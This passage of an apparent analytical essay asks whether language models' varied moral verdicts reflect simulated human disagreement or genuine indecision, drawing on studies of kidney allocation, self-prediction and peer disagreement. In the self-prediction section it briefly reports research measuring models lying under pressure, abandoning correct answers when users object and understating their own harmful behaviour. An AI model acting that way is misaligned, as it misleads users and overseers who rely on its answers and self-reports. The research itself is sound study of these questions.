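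Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the letter probabilities and the written percentages. Its top answer matches that of the letter probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages, and it is only slightly further from people's answers than the written percentages are. The average may help a researcher simulate a survey, but it doesn't help explain a spread of verdicts, because it merges the two distributions and the evidence is the difference between them.

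### Flat guesses and remembered polls

The same three researchers, Liu, Kaneko and Chu, had earlier used written percentages to measure models' own opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared the percentages with answers from 66 countries and regions to 144 World Values Survey questions. DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that it might have learned about the country indirectly, through regional media or texts in related languages.

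*Speak vs. Know* gives a simpler explanation. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model can match them well by giving every option the same percentage. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, equal percentages score 0.863 for Mongolia, and OLMo's written percentages scored 0.888, which is 0.025 higher. For the United States, equal percentages score 0.800 and OLMo scored 0.892, which is 0.092 higher.

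An estimate of 60/40 for the promise could likewise be a safe figure that the model gives for any question that sounds controversial. A researcher could test this by asking for estimates on many dilemmas with known human shares. If the estimates stay near 60/40 whether people divide 55/45 or 95/5, they contain almost no information about people. A mismatch between such an estimate and a 95/5 split in the model's own verdicts would then be poor evidence against sampling, because the estimate doesn't reflect whatever the model has learned about how people divide.

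A model may also have memorized a published poll. For example, 60% of American adults in the poll might excuse a certain kind of broken promise, while 95% of the forum replies in the training text excuse it. A model that imitates forum writers would then excuse it in 95% of its answers but still correctly estimate 60% for American adults. New dilemmas avoid this problem because no polls about them exist. Asking for separate estimates for American adults and the forum's users would also help.

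### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) brings the comparison closer to morality by asking models about reporting crimes. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprits from strangers to members of the witness's family. The prompt then asked "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?", and the model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the 1,296 prompts.

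On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting was right or whether they would report. When asked whether people report, they answered yes only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness. In a scenario where the witness's best friend has broken into a house, o3-mini replied that reporting this is right but that people don't do it out of loyalty to their friends. According to the paper, the models' decisions follow their judgments of what is right more closely than their predictions of what people do.

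This is evidence against the idea that these assistants answer "Do you report it?" by sampling from their own descriptions of what people do. But the 50% figure is not an estimate that half of people report crimes. A model that expects 70% of people to report a stranger and 30% to report a relative could answer yes every time for strangers and no every time for relatives. Its rate of yes answers would then depend on the share of scenarios that involve strangers.

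For the same reason, the figures don't measure a spread like the one in the promise example. Each rate covers 27 versions of a scenario, with different crimes and wordings. The paper's main text describes three runs of every prompt with different random seeds, while its appendix describes a single run. Either way, the rates mainly show how answers vary between prompts rather than between runs of the same prompt.

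What people do also differs from what they say they would do. Someone may believe that reporting a brother is right, say they would do it, and then keep quiet. A model that perfectly simulated such people would answer yes to "Do you report it?" and no to "Do people report it?", as these assistants often did. To test whether a model's verdicts are a sample of human verdicts, a researcher has to ask it what percentage of people would call an act permissible, not what percentage would do it.

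Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios. The paper describes their task as deciding whether each case should be reported. The models' predictions of behaviour correlated strongly with the annotators' answers, but this doesn't show whether those predictions were accurate.

The pattern didn't hold for every model either. In one of the four post-trained versions of OLMo that the study also tested, the rate of yes answers was higher when the question was about people (75%) than when it was about the model itself (60%). In two others, the rates for the model itself (61% and 53%) were between the rates for what is right (77% and 84%) and for what people do (13% and 11%). The relationship between the answers can evidently depend on the post-training.

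A model's answer to "Do you report it?" may not predict what it does when it has to act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found that OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about 19% of the scenarios in a subset that the researchers had selected partly by how the model acted. The figure was 58% with an explicit order from the operator. The paper notes that indecision can contribute to such mismatches. An undecided model that picked its verdict and its action separately would often contradict itself even without pressure.

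### Can a model predict its own answers?

The confidence question is useful only if the figure the model gives reflects how it answers. A more direct version is "If 100 users asked you this in separate conversations, how many times would you answer 'permissible'?" The researcher can then compare the model's prediction with the number of times it answers "permissible".

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with ethical dilemmas. They generated 750 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. Each model tested reasoned about a dilemma and then gave the probability that it would take each action. The researchers averaged these probabilities over ten runs. They also asked the model, without letting it reason first, to predict the probabilities it would reach by reasoning and, separately,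 to give its own probabilities.

With GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned probabilities than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has access to conclusions it hasn't yet reasoned its way to. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises misplaced confidence. If the reasoned probabilities are 60/40, an immediate answer of 95/5 gives a divergence of 0.80 bits, while a prediction of 50/50 gives 0.03 bits. Asking for a prediction may therefore have helped partly by making the model more cautious.

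Models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, averaged over all the benchmark's tasks. Some of this advantage could come from a model answering the dilemma again, because its quick verdict will usually be closer to its own reasoned verdict than another model's quick verdict is. The target was an average of written probabilities, not a count of verdicts, so a model could write "60%" after every run and still choose "permissible" all 100 times.

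Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used stricter controls and got mostly negative results. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The 12 model configurations included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model predicted how often it would show a behaviour under different conditions, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

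| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

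Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the predictions mostly reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

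None of these nine tests counted moral verdicts. Naphade and colleagues used more relevant questions, but Blandfort and Pawar's controls are better for checking whether a prediction is about the model itself. In the promise dilemma, the researcher should also ask the model how often a capable AI assistant would answer "permissible". If the model gives the same figure for itself and for assistants in general on every dilemma, its accuracy doesn't show that it has special knowledge of its own answers.

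*SelfReflect* (2025) studies a related question for open-ended answers, testing whether 20 models can summarise in one reply the range of answers they would give if sampled repeatedly. It reports that models can do this faithfully when independent samples are explicitly drawn first, but a researcher who has those samples can already count the answers.

### Asking both questions about the same moral dilemmas

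For each Reddit dilemma in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a researcher could also ask the model what percentage of the forum's users would give a particular verdict. Together with the existing verdicts, this would provide the share of users who gave that verdict, the share of the model's own answers that gave it, and the model's estimate of the users' share.

Dilemmas where the model's estimate is wrong would be the most useful. For example, 60% of the forum's users might say "permissible" when the model estimates 80%. If the model's verdicts simulate the population it describes, they should split about 80/20. If they reflect frequencies it learned from its training text but that its estimate doesn't capture, they should be closer to 60/40. An assistant with its own view could produce any split, including 95/5.

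A match on one dilemma can't settle the matter, since a speaker's own view might happen to be split 80/20. Across hundreds of dilemmas, the researcher could check whether the verdict shares equal the estimates or only correlate with them. As in comparisons with human shares, a single agent's doubt could explain a correlation much more easily than it could explain equality, especially on dilemmas where the estimates are wrong.

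The researcher could run the same test on a base model. To get its estimate of disagreement, they would give it the opening of a news report, such as "In a survey of the forum's users, the share who called this permissible was", and record the figure it generates next. To get its verdicts, they would have it continue a forum thread about the same dilemma. If simulated speakers explain the spread, the split among the verdicts should follow the estimate more closely in the base model than in its post-trained version.

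## What would show that the model itself is undecided?

A person is undecided about a moral question when their belief is divided among the possible answers. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord describe this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) as having some confidence in each of several moral claims or theories. For example, an adviser might be 60% confident that breaking a particular promise is permissible and 40% confident that it is wrong. People can disagree without any of them being undecided, since each may be certain. A random answer doesn't require indecision either, since someone with no beliefs about promises can toss a coin and report the result.

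A model's own indecision is easy to confuse with simulated human disagreement because the two often occur together. Someone may be undecided because they know that people are divided. The people a model simulates may themselves be undecided, in which case a model that copies the split in a survey also copies their indecision.

### Undecided but consistent

An undecided speaker can give the same answer every time, so a narrow spread doesn't prove conviction. A survey about kidney transplants shows how well forced choices hide indecision. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. Both groups saw the same 15 pairs. The second group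 chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. The table gives the votes on four of the questions.

| Question | Forced group: majority / minority patient | Coin group: majority / minority patient / coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 / 6 | 22 / 5 / 35 |
| 12 | 54 / 6 | 51 / 3 / 8 |
| 4 | 42 / 18 | 40 / 13 / 9 |
| 9 | 43 / 17 | 29 / 8 / 25 |

The forced group split identically on questions 10 and 12, but in the other group four times as many people chose the coin on question 10 as on question 12. Question 4 divided the forced group much more than question 10 did, yet few people in the other group chose the coin on it. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between minority votes in the forced group and coin choices in the other is nearly zero, although 15 questions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

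The undecided people don't seem to have chosen at random when they had to choose. If the two groups were alike, people who would have flipped a coin gave the kidney to the more popular patient about 71% of the time, and about 97% of the time on question 10. McElfresh and colleagues report that when the patients differed by only one drink, most people consistently preferred to flip a coin, but overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose.

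These figures compare different people, not repeated answers from one person. An interview study of similar choices, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), suggests how one person could be torn and still answer consistently. A participant who found a case very difficult fell back on the number of years each patient would live. Someone who always used that rule would give the same answer each time they saw the same case.

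Models may also have fallback rules. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a question doesn't give enough information to determine which option is preferred, models make predictable assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. A model using such a rule could give the same answer every time without having any basis for preferring it.

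Deliberate methods of handling moral uncertainty also remove the spread. A prompt in *MET* (2026) lists several for a model to choose from, including giving the most probable answer and maximising expected value. If an agent stays 60% confident in one moral theory and 40% in another, it will give the same verdict on the promise in all 100 conversations under either method.

### What disagreement should do to confidence

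Philosophers who write about peer disagreement ask how undecided a speaker should be when others disagree. A peer is someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, so neither should remain confident. Adam Elga (2007) defends the equal-weight view, on which you should think a peer as likely to be right as you are, unless you had reasons to think otherwise before the disagreement.

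Thomas Kelly replies that the equal-weight view leaves out the arguments themselves. Suppose the arguments strongly support "permissible", and one friend has weighed them correctly while the other has made a mistake. On the equal-weight view, both should end up with the same middling confidence, however well each reasoned. Kelly at first held that the friend who reasoned well may stay confident (the steadfast view). He later accepted that the other friend's opinion is also evidence, to be weighed along with the arguments.

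On the equal-weight view, a model that has learned that informed people split evenly on a moral question should be about 50% confident in either answer, and it should be least sure about the questions that divide people most. The spread of verdicts from a single reasonable speaker would therefore follow human disagreement.

On the steadfast view, a model that judges arguments well should sometimes be sure of its verdict even when people are evenly divided. If its doubt matches human disagreement on every question, the model may be judging the arguments poorly, it may be copying the proportion of people on each side, or the arguments may happen to be balanced on just those questions that divide people. To rule out the last explanation, a researcher would have to say which arguments are good, and researchers may disagree about that too.

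Elga himself thinks the equal-weight view requires less doubt in real moral disputes than it seems to. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each may already have had reason to doubt the other's judgment. It is also unclear who a model's peers are. A forum commenter who skims a post about a promise gives the model less reason for doubt than an ethicist who has studied promises does.

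A researcher could test how a model uses disagreement by inventing a dilemma and telling the model that 100 ethicists considered it separately and 90 said "permissible". A model that treats their verdicts as evidence should become nearly certain and answer "permissible" almost every time, while one that copies the proportions should do so about 90 times in 100. The test works best if the researcher also varies who holds the opinions, since a model that simply agrees with any majority in the prompt would be swayed just as much by 100 people who guessed.

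### Offering a way to be undecided

A researcher can test for indecision by adding "I cannot decide" to the possible answers. If the 60/40 split on the promise comes from one undecided speaker, many of the answers should move to the new option. If it comes from confident speakers who disagree, few should move, and the rest should still split about 60/40. The researcher should also vary the option's position in the list and include easy questions, on which a speaker who is undecided about the promise should still give a verdict.

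Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Who Gets the Kidney?* on eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model about 14 pairs of patients from the survey by McElfresh and colleagues, running the full set 60 times at temperature 1. Each run was one conversation, so the models could see their earlier answers in that run.

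When the models had to choose a patient, between 0.2% and 6.3% of their answers went against their own majority, compared with 17.3% of people's. When a coin flip was also an option, the models rarely chose it, while people in the original survey chose it about 30% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin flip with four other options, which said that both patients deserved the kidney, neither did, they were too similar, or the model needed more information. The models still rarely expressed indecision, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

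The conversation format may have hidden some indecision, because a model that has already chosen several patients may keep choosing patients to stay consistent. When the researchers asked each question separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin on two of the 14 questions, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always chose it on one. The patients in these questions differed only in drinking habits, the sort of difference on which most people had preferred a coin. The models' answers to these questions had no spread, because each model gave the same undecided answer every time.

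Raising the temperature to 2 made GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 almost always choose the coin. This is poor evidence of indecision, because the models also produced a lot of gibberish and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision.

#### Training models to choose the coin

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions from a second survey by McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people judged 40 pairs each. None of the four models chose the coin before this training, but afterwards they chose it in a substantial share of their answers. The best model, Qwen3 14B, predicted 66% of people's decisions on held-out pairs when the coin was an option, up from 45%. Without the coin, its accuracy rose from 58% to 77%.

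The trained models were poor at predicting when a given person would flip a coin. More than 60% of the models' flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the person's own flips. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a failure to learn people's subtler preferences. But some of this error was unavoidable, because the prompts didn't identify the person. If everyone flipped on 30% of questions, independently of one another, 70% of one person's flips would be on questions where another person had chosen a patient.

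The training also doesn't show that the models became undecided. A simple decision tree fitted to the same decisions was 64% accurate when the coin was an option, about as accurate as Qwen. The tree could output "flip a coin" without having any divided belief about kidneys. When a developer has trained a model to reproduce records of human indecision, the model's coin choices are better evidence of what the records contain than of indecision in the model.

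#### What an undecided answer means

Someone who chooses to flip a coin may be certain that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney, as McElfresh and colleagues note. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a related reason why people with settled views can look inconsistent. A person who wants a set of decisions to treat groups proportionately can't say what is right in one case without knowing the others, so their answers to single cases may vary even though they are sure of the overall pattern they want.

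Flanigan and Si also distinguish conflict from indifference. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has hardly any reason to pick either. Forced answers hide both states. One way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. Saving 1,001 strangers instead of 1,000 wouldn't settle the first choice, but almost any small reason would settle the second. In the promise example, the researcher could add that breaking the promise would also save the user a few minutes. This should usually settle the verdict if the model is indifferent, but make little difference if it is torn between weighty reasons.

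A missing answer is even weaker evidence of indecision. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that many apparent refusals to decide moral dilemmas were replies in the wrong format. Giving models an explicit option to express uncertainty may not always work either. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, such an option stopped models from making arbitrary assumptions in some settings but not in others.

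### One model and many people

The kidney study compares 60 runs of one model with answers from dozens of people. Dickerson and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people's moral judgments vary, and they want models to reflect that range. But the comparison can't show that a model is less undecided than a person, because people differ in how often they are undecided. In the second survey, 26 of the 132 people who could flip a coin never did, so a model that never flips differs from the group average but behaves like about a fifth of the people in it.

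In an appendix to the study, the researchers also test whether models can stand in for particular people. They gave a model 20 of one person's decisions and asked it to predict the next 20. Without the coin option, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% without the examples to 57% with them, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58% to 64%. A small neural network fitted only to the same 20 decisions reached 82%. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the randomness in one model's answers doesn't approximate the differences between people, and that repeated samples can't simply replace a varied group of respondents.

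The conclusion is probably right for these models, but this experiment supports it only indirectly. A model could imitate a different person in each new conversation and still be bad at working out a stranger's values from 20 examples. The narrow spreads under forced choice are better evidence, because if each run had simulated a new person from the surveyed population, about 17% of the answers should have favored the less popular patient.

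The fitted models also suggest that indecision varies from person to person. With the coin available, a decision tree fitted to 20 of a person's own choices was 71% accurate, compared with 64% for one fitted to 3,960 choices from everybody. Without the coin, the personal tree was no better (77% against 78%). Part of the difference must come from the people who never flipped, since they are easy to predict once you know who they are.

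### Stated confidence and frequency

Asking the model how confident it is can reveal indecision even when its verdicts never vary, as the second row of the table shows. In a separate copy of the conversation, the model should state its favoured verdict and how confident it is in that verdict.

| Verdicts across 100 conversations | About 60% confident each time | Nearly 100% confident each time |
|---|---|---|
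| 60 "permissible", 40 "wrong" | Undecided speaker who answers in proportion to its confidence | Confident speakers who disagree |
| 100 "permissible" | Undecided speaker who always gives its favoured verdict | Settled speaker |

The upper right cell could also describe an agent that adopts one moral theory per conversation. An assistant trained to sound modest might also claim 60% confidence on everything. Its confidence figures mean little unless they rise on easy questions and predict other behaviour, such as how readily it changes its verdict.

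### Arguments on each side

Arguments should move an undecided speaker more than a confident one. Suppose each argument triples the odds of the verdict it supports. A speaker who is 60% confident in "permissible" would move to 82% after an argument for it, or to 33% after an argument against it. In a crowd split 60/40, with every member 99% sure of their own verdict, the share of "permissible" answers would move only to 61% or 58%.

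This difference is much larger than most effects in this area, so 100 conversations with each argument would usually be enough to detect it. But an assistant that agrees with the latest thing it reads would move just as far, so the researcher should also include bad arguments and easy questions. A speaker who is 99% sure of a verdict should stay above 97% after the argument that triples the odds against it. If the model also drops to 60% on an easy question, it is probably deferring to the user.

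A further check is to give the model both arguments in the same conversation and vary their order. If the arguments are equally strong, an undecided speaker should end up about where it started in either order. A model that follows the last argument will change its verdict when the order changes.

### Further information and deferral

An undecided speaker also has a reason to find out more or let someone else decide. Suppose a model loses one point for a wrong verdict but can give up some points to consult a perfectly reliable adviser. At 60% confidence, its expected loss from answering immediately is 0.4 points, so it should be willing to give up to 0.4 points for the advice. At 99% confidence, it should give up at most 0.01. A crowd of confident speakers would therefore give up almost nothing for advice, even if their combined verdicts split 60/40.

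No such adviser exists for morality, but the researcher can let the model ask the user a question before it answers, though this causes a delay. If the model asks whether the friend is relying on the promise, and its verdict depends on the answer, it was unsure partly because it lacked a fact. If it asks for details and then gives the same verdict whatever they are, asking may just be a habit. Similarly, an assistant trained to recommend professionals may defer on medical questions it finds easy.

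The rarity of "I need more information" in the kidney study is weak evidence against this kind of doubt, because choosing that answer provided no information. The test can also miss an agent that is torn over the promise but thinks no fact, argument or adviser could help, since it has no reason to seek any of them.

### Whose indecision would it be?

Suppose an assistant passes all these tests: it often answers that it cannot decide about the promise, gives about 60% confidence, responds to good arguments and generates relevant questions. People may still disagree about whether it is undecided, because they disagree about whether it has a mind that could be undecided.

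Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, though the characters it plays can appear to have them. Their example is a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. If it names France as the champions, it resembles a person who sincerely believes something false, but on their account it is playing a helpful person from 2018. Likewise, on this view, a model that says it is torn about the promise is playing a thoughtful adviser, who might say the same. The best argument for this view is that a change of prompt can make the same network speak as someone sure of either verdict, and nothing in a base model marks one of these characters as its real voice.

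On the simulator view, the tests can show whether the character in a conversation is undecided and whether the model keeps producing undecided characters in new conversations, but they can't show that the model itself is undecided. This argument is weaker for current assistants because Shanahan and colleagues, writing in 2023, were discussing base models and set later training aside.

Post-training may give a model something a base model lacks, a single character whose views count as the model's own. The account of post-training as persona selection holds that the assistant's traits are stable and explain most of what it does. If that is right, it is natural to treat the assistant as the one who is undecided. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs. We usually judge that a friend is undecided from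 how they hesitate, listen and ask for advice, without examining their brain. On this view, an assistant that behaves in equivalent ways across many conversations and wordings meets the same standard for being undecided.

Someone who takes this position can accept all the tests, provided that the results hold from one conversation to the next. The hard case is an assistant that is firm within each conversation but gives one verdict in 60% of conversations and the opposite verdict in the other 40%, because anyone who holds the position then needs a principled way to decide how many characters there are.

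A more sceptical position is that there is no fact of the matter about whether the model itself is undecided. We developed words like "undecided" for creatures with one body and a continuous memory. The 100 conversations about the promise share a network but no memories, and we could apply the word to the network, the assistant character or each separate conversation. Similarly, if every voter in a country is certain and the vote splits 60/40, two commentators could disagree about whether the country is undecided while agreeing about how everyone will vote. Describing the model as simulating different speakers predicts exactly the same verdicts as describing it as one agent torn between theories, which supports this position.

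A sceptic who thinks there is no fact about whose indecision the tests reveal can still use them all to predict how the model will behave. But saying that the model is undecided and saying that it is simulating people who disagree can imply all the same moral verdicts and still differ in other ways, such as whether the speaker's claimed home town changes along with its verdict, or what happens inside the network before it answers. The sceptic's case would be much stronger if the two descriptions matched on these points too.
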